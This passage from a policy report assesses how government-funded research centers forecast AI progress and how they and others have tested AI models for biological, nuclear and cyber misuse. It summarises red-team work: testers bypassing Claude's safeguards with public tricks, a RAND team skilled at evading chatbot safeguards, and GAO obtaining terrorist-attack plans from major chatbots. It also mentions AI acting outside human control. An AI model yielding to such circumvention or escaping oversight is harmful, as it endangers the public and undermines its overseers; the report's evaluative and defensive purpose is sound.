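The Energy Department had reasons to supervise its laboratories. Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, lost track of two computer hard drives in 2000. In 2004 it closed for seven months after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. The closure cost $370 million, about as much as the Defense Department spent on its five study centers in fiscal 2018, excluding intelligence work. GAO has listed the Energy Department's contract management as at high risk of waste and fraud since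 the early 1990s, but in 2009 it narrowed the warning to certain programs.

Since 2002 the department has tried to approve fewer individual actions and rely more on information from the laboratories' own management systems. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, urged caution in 2013 because some laboratories' systems were more mature than others and the department needed to verify that the systems could catch problems early.

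Critics of close supervision are more persuasive about research and routine business than about dangerous materials and secrets. An AI center would have secrets too, such as unreleased models and the results of classified tests, and its sponsor should be strict about protecting them, but it could do this without approving each experiment. An official who must approve every step can also stop research that might embarrass the agency, so close supervision can both slow a center's work and reduce its independence.

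### Whether the advice was right

These reviews mostly check procedures, costs and customers' opinions, and seldom check whether the advice was correct. In 2019, for example, GAO described a RAND study of why weapons programs went over budget. Officials said the study had helped persuade the department to change its policies and training to improve cost estimates. GAO did not report whether the estimates became more accurate.

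Auditors can compare a policy with a rule much more easily than they can judge a forecast about a weapon that nobody has built. A sponsor's satisfaction with advice is a poor measure of its accuracy. Lyndon Johnson's administration might well have given JASON's criticism of the bombing of North Vietnam a low score, but the criticism has held up well. Surveys at the end of a project are also often done before anyone can know how the advice turned out.

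Auditors checking whether a center's studies were correct would need a complete list of them, including the classified ones, to draw a random sample. The defense study centers started about 600 projects a year between 2013 and 2017, enough to sample from. Many would contain no claim that later events could test, and the auditors would have to report how many they dropped for this reason.

The centers would also have to write their advice in a form that someone could check. If a center tells an agency that a new AI model "poses limited risk" to power stations, almost any later event would fit that statement. Auditors could check the center's advice more easily if it gave a probability, such as a 10 percent chance that someone will use the model to cause a blackout within a year. One blackout would not prove that forecast wrong, but over a hundred such forecasts, about ten of the events should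 occur.

Auditors would also need to know what the agency did with the advice. If it acted on a warning and nothing bad happened, the warning may have been correct or unnecessary. A later test could sometimes help settle this. For instance, researchers could give the same model better tools and more time and see whether it could do what the center had said it could not.

A good score would mean little unless the auditors could compare it with how well private firms, the agency's own staff and the model's developer had predicted the answers to the same questions. They would also need a fairly large sample. If a center was right in 21 of 30 cases and private firms in 18 of 30, the difference could easily be luck.

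Finally, someone other than the center or its sponsor would have to judge the advice. In *Performance Management and Assessment of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, Greenfield, Evans and colleagues (2022) drew lessons on how to assess the centers from academic research and practical guidance. Those lessons may be useful, but they wrote them for RAND, which runs four of the centers. GAO could organize an independent audit with help from outside experts, although it would have trouble finding AI experts with no ties to the developers. An audit of advice on AI would at least produce answers sooner than an audit of advice on nuclear weapons, because people can often test a claim about an AI model within months.

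## What these institutions have written about AI, checked against later events

JASON, Lincoln Laboratory and RAND all published broad assessments of AI between 2017 and 2019, and enough time has passed to check many of their claims. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report for the Pentagon, makes the boldest claims. Its main judgment about where AI was heading proved wrong within a few years, but its warnings about the reliability of neural networks still hold.

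### What the Pentagon asked

The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned the study in 2016. The office was interested in artificial general intelligence, which JASON defined as machines that could do any task a person might do. It believed the country had to develop the science behind such machines because existing robots and software worked poorly in unfamiliar surroundings.

It asked JASON four questions. The first two were whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of all kinds, and whether they had made enough progress on reasoning and planning in open-ended situations. The third was whether they understood human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would trust and that could represent their users' goals. The fourth, which cited a 2015 open letter about AI signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others,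 was whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what people wanted.

JASON heard from 17 people on three days in June and July 2016. David Han, an official in the sponsor's office, arranged the briefings, all unclassified. Only one speaker, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company. Seven of the talks had general or human-level AI in their titles, so JASON did not simply overlook the subject. One was by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had already warned publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous.

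JASON's answers were mostly no. It wrote that progress in AI was enormous but still came one subject at a time, and that methods of verifying AI systems were immature.

### Its account of deep learning

Much of the report explains deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, to readers with a technical background. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Without such a rule, a network with many layers could do no more than a single layer. To train the network, a computer compares its answer with the correct one, then works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process over millions of examples.

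Researchers had the basic methods of deep learning by the 1980s. JASON explained that deep learning took off only after 2010, when researchers had large collections of labeled examples and fast enough chips, especially the graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games. Between 2011 and 2015, computers' error rate at captioning images fell from 25 percent to about 3 percent, compared with about 5 percent for people.

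JASON also understood that making networks more accurate required increasing their size, the amount of training data and the computing power together. In 2016, researchers usually kept a network small enough for 8 to 16 GPUs to train it within two weeks. Companies later used clusters thousands of times larger. JASON had described most of the method these companies used, but it did not predict the effect of spending vastly more money on it.

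The report describes how to train a network to predict the next word of a sentence, and suggests using the result to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. In June 2017, five months after the report came out, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that made such training work much better at a large scale. Developers built the later chatbots mainly by training transformers to predict the next word in huge collections of text.

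### General AI

JASON thought general AI had "high visibility, disproportionate to its size or present level of success," which was a fair description of the research in 2016. Its biggest mistake was to see no sign of a revolution in general AI to match the one in deep learning, and to expect that deep learning might affect general AI only modestly.

By late 2026 a single model could write software, translate, interpret images and solve research problems in mathematics. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involved software. These models cannot do everything a person can, so general AI in JASON's strict sense has not arrived, but deep learning has brought it much closer.

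Part of the problem was that JASON treated general AI as a small field of research, a minor part of "knowledge representation and reasoning," when it could also grow out of a different field. Some of the briefers worked on cognitive architectures, programs that try to reproduce the structure of human thought, but today's models did not come from those projects. JASON's recommendation that the Pentagon spend only modestly on general AI therefore looks better than the reasoning behind it. If the Pentagon had spent heavily on what researchers called general AI in 2016, it would probably have paid for the wrong projects.

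One passage in the report was a better forecast than its main conclusion. It notes that no computer could yet look at a photograph of an accordion player and discuss whether a bystander would put money in the player's tip bag. But JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between this and what computers could already do, and thought, correctly, that deep learning might manage it with a large enough record of human activities.

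### Existential threats

According to JASON, most computer scientists thought that claims of "existential threats" from AI were "at best uninformed." JASON clearly agreed, since it added that the claims did not fit the direction of AI research. The press also took this as JASON's own view, as in Motherboard's article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

JASON supported its view with a 2016 report by a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had considered the period up to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind." Even Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organized the open letter, told Motherboard that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. But JASON's wording did not allow for the possibility that someone could think a danger is distant and still take it seriously.

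AI has not caused a catastrophe on that scale, but that is weak evidence about what more capable systems could do. It is easier to check whether informed people rejected the idea. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The third, Yann LeCun, remained skeptical. Experts still disagree about the danger, but it was wrong to call the concern "uninformed" even in 2017.

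### Reliability and other claims that held

JASON's most useful warning was that deep learning was weak on all the "ilities", engineers' term for properties such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. JASON thought this weakness might be hard to remove.

JASON gave the example of a network that identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers calculated which tiny changes to the pixels would push the network toward a different answer, and added them. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON explained that a color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so it is a point in a space of three million dimensions. The network has to divide this space into regions for pandas, gibbons and everything else. Even a huge training set covers very little of the space,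 so there will always be pockets where the network is wrong, and nobody can check them all.

Models have become much more reliable since then, but the problem remains. In November 2026, Google researchers published a test called Humanity's First Exam, with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use. Still, as JASON pointed out, an error rate that is fine for a homework helper could be unacceptable in a weapon. Researchers also cannot yet fully explain how a large network reaches its answers.

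JASON contradicted itself on self-driving vehicles. It wrote in its summary that they were held back more by policy than by technology, but in a later chapter, about military vehicles, that civilian experience pointed to at least a decade of hard work. One difficulty it gave was road construction, where a car might have to tell new lane markings from misleading old ones. The later chapter was right. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but that month California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

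The report's smaller claims had mixed results.

| JASON's claim in 2017 | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only large organizations could do more and more of the leading research | Held: a few companies build the most capable models |
| Most models would need regular retraining | Held: developers replace their models often |
| Rule-based systems and imitations of the brain were not about to leap forward | Mostly held: large neural networks produced most of the progress |
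| Neural networks would become parts of larger hybrid systems | Partly held: models use search engines and other software, but the network usually decides when |
| Statistical models built on explicit assumptions would stay competitive, especially for defense | Mostly failed: they remain useful for special purposes, but neural networks took over most tasks |
| Neural networks depended on large labeled data sets, except in special cases | Failed for language: models learn mostly from unlabeled text |

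JASON based its recommendations mostly on the claims that held up. It urged the Pentagon to help make AI a proper engineering discipline, save operational data for research, give researchers shared data and computing power, and employ people who knew the field well enough to buy wisely. An agency that did this would have been fairly well prepared for general-purpose models, even though JASON did not expect them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that officials carefully considered all of JASON's reports when deciding what research to fund, but did not name any decision that this report had changed.

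### Lincoln Laboratory's study

Lincoln Laboratory avoided JASON's mistake by leaving general AI out of its own AI study. The director's office had requested the study, mainly for the division that works on cybersecurity and information sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Martinez, Malyska and colleagues (2019) noted "significant angst" about general AI but concentrated on narrow AI, meaning systems that help people with particular kinds of task. The same limit, "Narrow AI not General AI," appeared on a slide in *AI Study*, Martinez's (2019) presentation of the results that September.

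This was a reasonable choice for a laboratory deciding what to build next. It also meant nobody could learn from the study whether general AI deserved any attention.

In the study, Martinez and colleagues did make some forecasts, which assumed that the government would invest at once. They expected that AI could help people find interesting content in large amounts of data within two years, help teams of people and machines work together in three to four years, and use context in five years or more. For example, a system might assign higher confidence to a suspicious vehicle if it had information that the vehicle was parked at a terrorist compound.

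General-purpose models could combine images and background information in this way by about 2024, so the last forecast was roughly right about the technology. But the laboratory forecast when military and intelligence users would have such systems, and much of the evidence about that is secret. The laboratory also expected researchers to assemble systems from separate parts for preparing data, running algorithms and working with people, whereas companies trained one large network to do many jobs.

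Martinez and colleagues also found that past AI breakthroughs came, on average, 18 years after someone first proposed the algorithm but only about three years after a suitable data set became available. The 18-year figure would have been a poor guide to what followed, since ChatGPT appeared about five years after the transformer. The finding about data was more useful because it suggested that known methods could suddenly become powerful once researchers had enough data to train them.

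### RAND's assessment of the Pentagon

Congress's defense bill for fiscal 2019 required a study of the Pentagon's position in AI. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the Pentagon's AI work, gave the job to RAND's National Defense Research Institute. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) is based on 102 interviews, six historical case studies and a review of the Pentagon's AI spending.

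RAND's 2019 report "The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence" concluded that the Pentagon was in a weak position on AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy had no way to measure progress, its data were often missing or unusable, and it had no clear system for tracking its AI experts. The report also found that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it would work safely, which agreed with JASON's warning two years earlier.

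Tarraf and colleagues found that the Pentagon had not given the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had commissioned their study, enough authority, money or visibility to do its job. They may well have been right, and the Pentagon folded the center into a larger office in 2022. But the center would also have welcomed the finding, since it criticized the Pentagon rather than the center itself.

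RAND gave rough dates for when the Pentagon could use AI widely, assuming that it started investing in 2019.

| Type of use | Example | RAND's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative work | Managing health records | By about 2024 |
| Support for military missions | Finding objects in drone video | Mostly between 2024 and 2029 |
| Combat systems | AI in weapons | Mostly after 2029 |

It is too early to judge most of these forecasts. RAND's forecast for office work may have been too optimistic. In March 2025 Dan Tadross of Scale AI told a Senate subcommittee that the military was still stuck in a "research and pilot mindset," though his company sells AI services to the Pentagon and he had an obvious interest in saying so. The forecast also depended on the Pentagon making the right investments, so a delay would not show that RAND had misjudged the technology.

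RAND's description of the technology became outdated quickly. Tarraf and colleagues called deep learning "somewhat artisanal" because engineers often had to build a system by hand for one purpose and could not easily use it for another. They noted in a footnote that transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, might eventually change this. They also reported serious doubts about whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, would be useful outside games and simulations. Reinforcement learning later became an important part of training language models.

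An early sign of the change came in February 2019, before RAND's government interviews began, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had learned only to predict text but could attempt several language tasks without being trained specifically for any of them. RAND interviewed people from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, but not from OpenAI or Google. It wanted to talk to more companies but could not arrange it, and a new AI center could have the same difficulty.

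### What other experts expected

Like these advisers, many experts expected general AI to be far away. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a background report for members of Congress, stated that experts generally agreed it would take "many decades." The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey collectively gave it an even chance of arriving within 45 years.

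Some people were much more dismissive of general AI than JASON was. Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of a British society for AI research, told Motherboard in 2017 that it was "not even possible." When the Federation of American Scientists summarized JASON's report that January, it added that sentient machines might always remain fiction, which JASON had not claimed.

JASON's mistake is easier to excuse because so many experts were wrong, but this also weakens the case for paying for its advice, since the Pentagon could have learned the common opinion from a survey. Independent advisers are most valuable when they notice that the common opinion is mistaken, or at least rests on little evidence.

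### RAND changes its view

By 2025 RAND was treating general AI as something to plan for. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president whose name is unrelated to the MITRE corporation, testified at the same hearing as Tadross. He called the arrival of general AI "plausible" and its consequences profound, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people.

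RAND's 2025 paper "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" says that general AI might give one country a sudden decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to respond in kind. It might gradually shift the balance of power toward the countries that adopted it best. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons. It might act on its own, outside human control. The race to build it might cause a war even if nobody managed to build it.

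In 2017 JASON had dismissed a danger close to that of an AI acting outside human control. RAND also studied the most extreme version of this danger. A May 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. After working through each scenario, they thought this would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out. Such an analysis is more helpful to an official than a statement about what most computer scientists believe.

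The obvious reason for RAND's new interest is that the models had improved enormously, but the large gifts it received for AI work in 2023 probably contributed too. Mitre's witness avoided predicting a date and told the senators that the pace of progress was uncertain and "hotly debated." The five problems he listed are possibilities, so later events can't easily prove him wrong. JASON made more definite claims, which were easier to check.

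### Why JASON got general AI wrong

The questions partly explain this. The Pentagon asked what researchers had achieved so far, and JASON's answers were mostly correct for 2016, but nobody asked it to estimate the chance of general AI within ten or twenty years. Still, the sponsor was hopeful about general AI, so it is unlikely to have pushed JASON toward skepticism. JASON's remark about existential threats also went beyond the questions, since the Pentagon had mentioned the open letter only to ask whether people could trust and verify AI systems.

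The report does not list its authors, so it is hard to tell how much JASON's membership mattered. JASON's members choose one another, and many are physicists. People from outside AI might have too readily accepted the beliefs of the professors who briefed them. But all the participants in Lincoln Laboratory's study had to be practicing AI researchers, and they decided to give general AI little attention. The prominent researchers whom JASON quoted were also reassuring. A JASON with more AI professors would probably have written something similar.

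Researchers from OpenAI or DeepMind might have influenced JASON more. Both companies were openly trying to build general AI in 2016, but neither sent anyone to brief JASON. They also had a financial reason to say general AI was possible, so JASON would have had to decide whether they were well informed or just promoting their work. The government now faces the same problem with advice from AI companies.

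The state of the field was probably the main cause, since groups with quite different members and questions had similar expectations. But it does not explain why JASON was so confident. JASON knew that deep learning's success had been "unforeseen," which was a good reason to be cautious about what deep learning would do next.

Author names, early drafts and notes from the 2016 discussions could show whether anyone in JASON disagreed and why they failed to persuade the others. For future studies, a sponsor could give the same questions and briefings to separate panels of physicists, AI professors, company researchers and professional forecasters, and ask each panel for probabilities. If all the panels gave similar wrong answers, the sponsor could attribute the error to the state of the field. If one panel did much better over many questions, the choice of members would more likely explain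 the difference.

Regular updates would also show how quickly a group corrects itself. CNA, the parent of the Center for Naval Analyses, published a report of more than 300 pages on military AI in January 2017, the same month as JASON's. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ilachinski, 2020) updated it less than four years later. JASON does not appear to have published a follow-up to its own report.

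## What they have learned by testing AI models

JASON, Lincoln Laboratory and RAND based their early assessments of AI on briefings, interviews and published research. Since 2023, RAND and some of the Energy Department's laboratories have also tested AI models. Officials can learn more from a good test than from a general opinion about AI, but the result applies only to the models tested and the versions the testers could use.

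### RAND's experiment on planning a biological attack

In 2023 people inside and outside AI companies warned that chatbots might help terrorists make biological weapons. Much of the evidence consisted of individual cases in which a chatbot had given someone an alarming answer. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked whether such answers would help an attacker more than an ordinary internet search would.

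The main experiment had 12 teams of three researchers. Each team played a group planning an attack in one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and the third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND did not identify the products. It assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks to write a plan, with no more than 80 hours of work per person.

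Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met to discuss them, and then gave final ratings. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security ratings by taking the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 for biology and 1 for security would score 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. The researchers chose the stricter method because an attack fails if either part fails.

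| Information available | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either chatbot | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a chatbot did slightly worse on average. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). The experts considered none of the teams' plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 probably could not help with planning such an attack.

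Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect that runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The teams also differed a lot in skill. RAND ran three extra teams in one scenario, all with chatbots. Two that knew little about biology or chatbots got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The third, whose members were expert at getting around chatbots' safeguards, got the highest. Judging by its chat logs, it did so mostly through careful reading of published research. Only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the discussion that tended to lower the other teams' scores.

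A written plan is also a long way from an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by terrorists. That criticism seems fair, though Mouton and colleagues were more careful elsewhere in their report. They noted that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful, and advised watching later models.

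AI companies and their partners gave RAND secure access to the chatbots. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it mostly went back to searching the internet, so the experiment measured what an attacker could get from the chatbot, not all the information it contained. RAND used no classified information. It paid for the work with gifts and its own income, so no federal sponsor had ordered the study from one of RAND's centers. Of the three peer reviewers Mouton and colleagues named, two had posts at RAND and the third was affiliated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs federal centers. The House committee members' complaint about RAND's peer review was reasonable, though the scores are public and anyone can redo the statistics.

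### What RAND concluded about newer models

RAND's later publications express more concern. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that three models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They asked the models about a demanding laboratory procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They also disputed the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text.

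Brent and McKelvey's conclusion is stronger than RAND's earlier one, but their evidence is weaker in some ways. They had conversations with the models and did not compare people who used a model with people who didn't. RAND published the paper in a series for experts' perspectives, not as a research report. The models had certainly improved since 2023, but the method had changed too, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in conclusions came from the models.

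A larger trial by another organization, Active Site, found no clear benefit even with models from 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either language models or only the internet, and asked them to do hands-on tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of the people with models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without (p = 0.759).

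Many people took this result as support for the importance of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation for part of it. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, read the participants' chats and notebooks. One early step required only making the right choices on paper, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as succeeding. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with choices that could work. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent when all 56 are counted.

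The models had often given these people wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, and the researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That is plausible, but most beginners might still be unable to do the work even with better advice, and only another trial could show whether they can.

RAND has also tested what models can do without human help. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary by a writer at the University of Virginia, RAND asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to design DNA that a laboratory machine could make. Models older than GPT-5 consistently made an error that would have ruined the result. The three newest, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reliably avoided it. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused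 every request that involved influenza, so those two succeeded only with a harmless protein.

In June 2026 RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues 2026), which tested whether seven newer models could choose and run specialized biology software that normally takes an expert to operate. Four of the models came from American companies, and three were Chinese models that anyone can download. Six of the seven scored above 80 percent on multiple-choice questions about which program did what. They did worse when a question described a particular project. Most of the models could run the two programs in the test, but not every time. Lee and colleagues concluded that such models might make the software usable for people without much expertise.

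The American models often refused in this test as well, and RAND counted a refusal as a failure, so a low score could mean either that a model lacked the ability or that it refused to use it. The difference might not matter to an official deciding whether to worry about ordinary users, but if someone stole the model or found a way around its safeguards, only the ability would matter. Lee and colleagues used the paid access that developers offer to customers, so they did not need special permission to test the American models, but they also could not have the safeguards turned off. Private donors, including Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the study.

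Many of the standard tests are now too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They found that many biology questions no longer distinguished between models. The recent gains were mostly on hard tasks, which researchers think matter most for real danger.

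Together, RAND's publications make it likely that the 2024 result is out of date, but they do not establish how much more dangerous the newer models are. RAND does not appear to have repeated its original experiment with those models. Doing so, especially with more teams of similar skill, would be the most direct way to measure the difference.

### The NNSA and Anthropic

RAND could study biological risks without secret information, but studying nuclear weapons risks that way would be much harder. If a chatbot explains how part of a bomb works, the NNSA and its laboratories can tell whether the explanation is right, but the chatbot's developer may be unable to, because the correct answer is classified.

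Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024 to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first made the tests public that November. NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming the models in a secure setting, posing as malicious users to try to get dangerous answers.

The NNSA, its laboratories and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs based on what its staff had learned from the red teaming, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic then turned the list into the classifier.

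Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations with the NNSA to test the classifier, and the NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore used some example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each prompt had the right label. The two then made improvements and repeated the process.

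Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole set. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful.

In real conversations, few people who ask about nuclear physics are building a bomb, so the rate of false alarms matters more than overall accuracy. The test had few harmless prompts with which to measure that rate. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right, but it would raise 10,000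 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which analyzed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Both results are good signs, but Anthropic did not publish error rates for real use.

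The NNSA identified what was dangerous and checked the labels. Anthropic supplied the model, wrote most of the test, built the classifier and published the figures. This was a sensible way to build a safeguard quickly, and the NNSA's part makes the result more believable than a company's test of its own product. It was still not an independent assessment, since Anthropic had an interest in a good score. The NNSA could provide a stronger assessment by writing prompts that Anthropic never saw and publishing the score itself.

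Neither partner appears to have published how the Claude models did in the year of red teaming. The red teaming was the part of the work closest to independent advice, because government experts decided what to ask. Some of the findings would have to stay secret, since an account of what a chatbot got right about a nuclear weapon would be useful to someone building one. But the NNSA could probably say whether each new model was more helpful than the last without revealing anything dangerous.

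### Tests by other federally funded centers

Researchers at Los Alamos, one of the NNSA's laboratories, also began testing OpenAI's GPT-4o on biology in July 2024, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). People asked the model for help with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells, so the test could measure both how useful it was to scientists and how much it might help someone with bad intentions. Los Alamos does not seem to have published full results.

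MITRE has published at least one comparable test in cybersecurity. In *OCCULT* (2025), Kouremetis and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether language models could help carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 percent of their multiple-choice questions correctly. Anyone can download the model, so MITRE could test it without DeepSeek's help. A high score on such questions is evidence of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a model could break into a real network.

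Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute worked with OpenAI in 2024 on a paper about how to evaluate models for cybersecurity. No test of a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 by the institute or Lincoln Laboratory appears to be public. Apart from the work with Anthropic, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do not seem to have published tests of a model's dangerous abilities either.

They may have done more in secret. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, Axios reported. Secret results could be very useful to the officials who see them, but they give outsiders no reason to trust the testers. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that people should not have to accept important claims about AI just because they trust an institution. The public would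 currently have to accept such claims from most of the federal centers on trust.

### Testing inside the government

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute use civil servants to do similar work. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release. That November, CAISI published the results of a joint test with the British institute of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its knowledge of biology, its ability to carry out cyberattacks and develop software, and its safeguards. The American testers got around the safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

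For these reports, government testers had early access to two companies' best models, and they published a finding about safeguards that was unfavorable to Anthropic. MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory have published nothing comparable. Evidently, testers did not have to be outside the civil service to get access to the models or to criticize them, though that status is supposed to be one of the advantages of an FFRDC.

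Government testers have their own interests. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The evidence may well be sound, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American companies. An outside center with the same results might have convinced more people in other countries. A center such as MITRE could have downloaded the models as easily as CAISI could.

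The British institute continues to publish its methods as well as its findings. In October 2026 it described a test, designed with SecureBio, of whether AI agents could rebuild specialized biology programs from limited public information. If they could, developers would find it harder to prevent misuse by keeping such programs private. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) reports that the institute shares its research with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. RAND, which advises the American government, also used the institute's testing software, Inspect, for its June 2026 experiments.

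The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, is now taking a leading part in testing AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the government's new testing program was voluntary and that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined. Like the NNSA with nuclear weapons, the NSA has secret knowledge of cyberattacks that a company would find hard to match, but it still has to ask companies for their models.

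A tester can learn a good deal about models already on sale without the developer's cooperation. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that GAO had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that their safeguards did not stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks. But such tests happen after the public already has the model. A tester who wants to warn the government before release, or to turn off the safeguards and see everything a model can do, needs the developer's cooperation.

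Developers have given that cooperation to several kinds of organizations. SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of a model with its biology filter switched off, which RAND could not do in its 2026 tests. SecureBio is not an FFRDC, and an FFRDC's special access to data would not have gotten it the same models without the developer's consent.

The nuclear laboratories have been in a stronger position than the other centers because Anthropic could not get their expertise anywhere else. Only people who are allowed to know nuclear secrets can tell a company whether its model reveals them. In biology and cybersecurity, where much of the relevant knowledge is public, a developer can hire its own experts or choose among several outside testers. It might choose the most skilled tester, but it could also choose the one least likely to publish unfavorable results.

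## Proposals for a new AI center or panel

Of the main proposals for a new AI adviser, only a 2025 Senate bill would force developers to hand their models over to the government. Most of the others would let developers refuse a pre-release test. They differ more in who would employ the testers, who would pay them and who would see the results.

### A national laboratory under the Commerce Department

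The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, within two years. Its staff would develop better ways to measure what AI models can do, test American and foreign models for security problems, and help write international standards. They would also advise on which models and chips need export controls, support trade negotiations, and help promote American AI exports.

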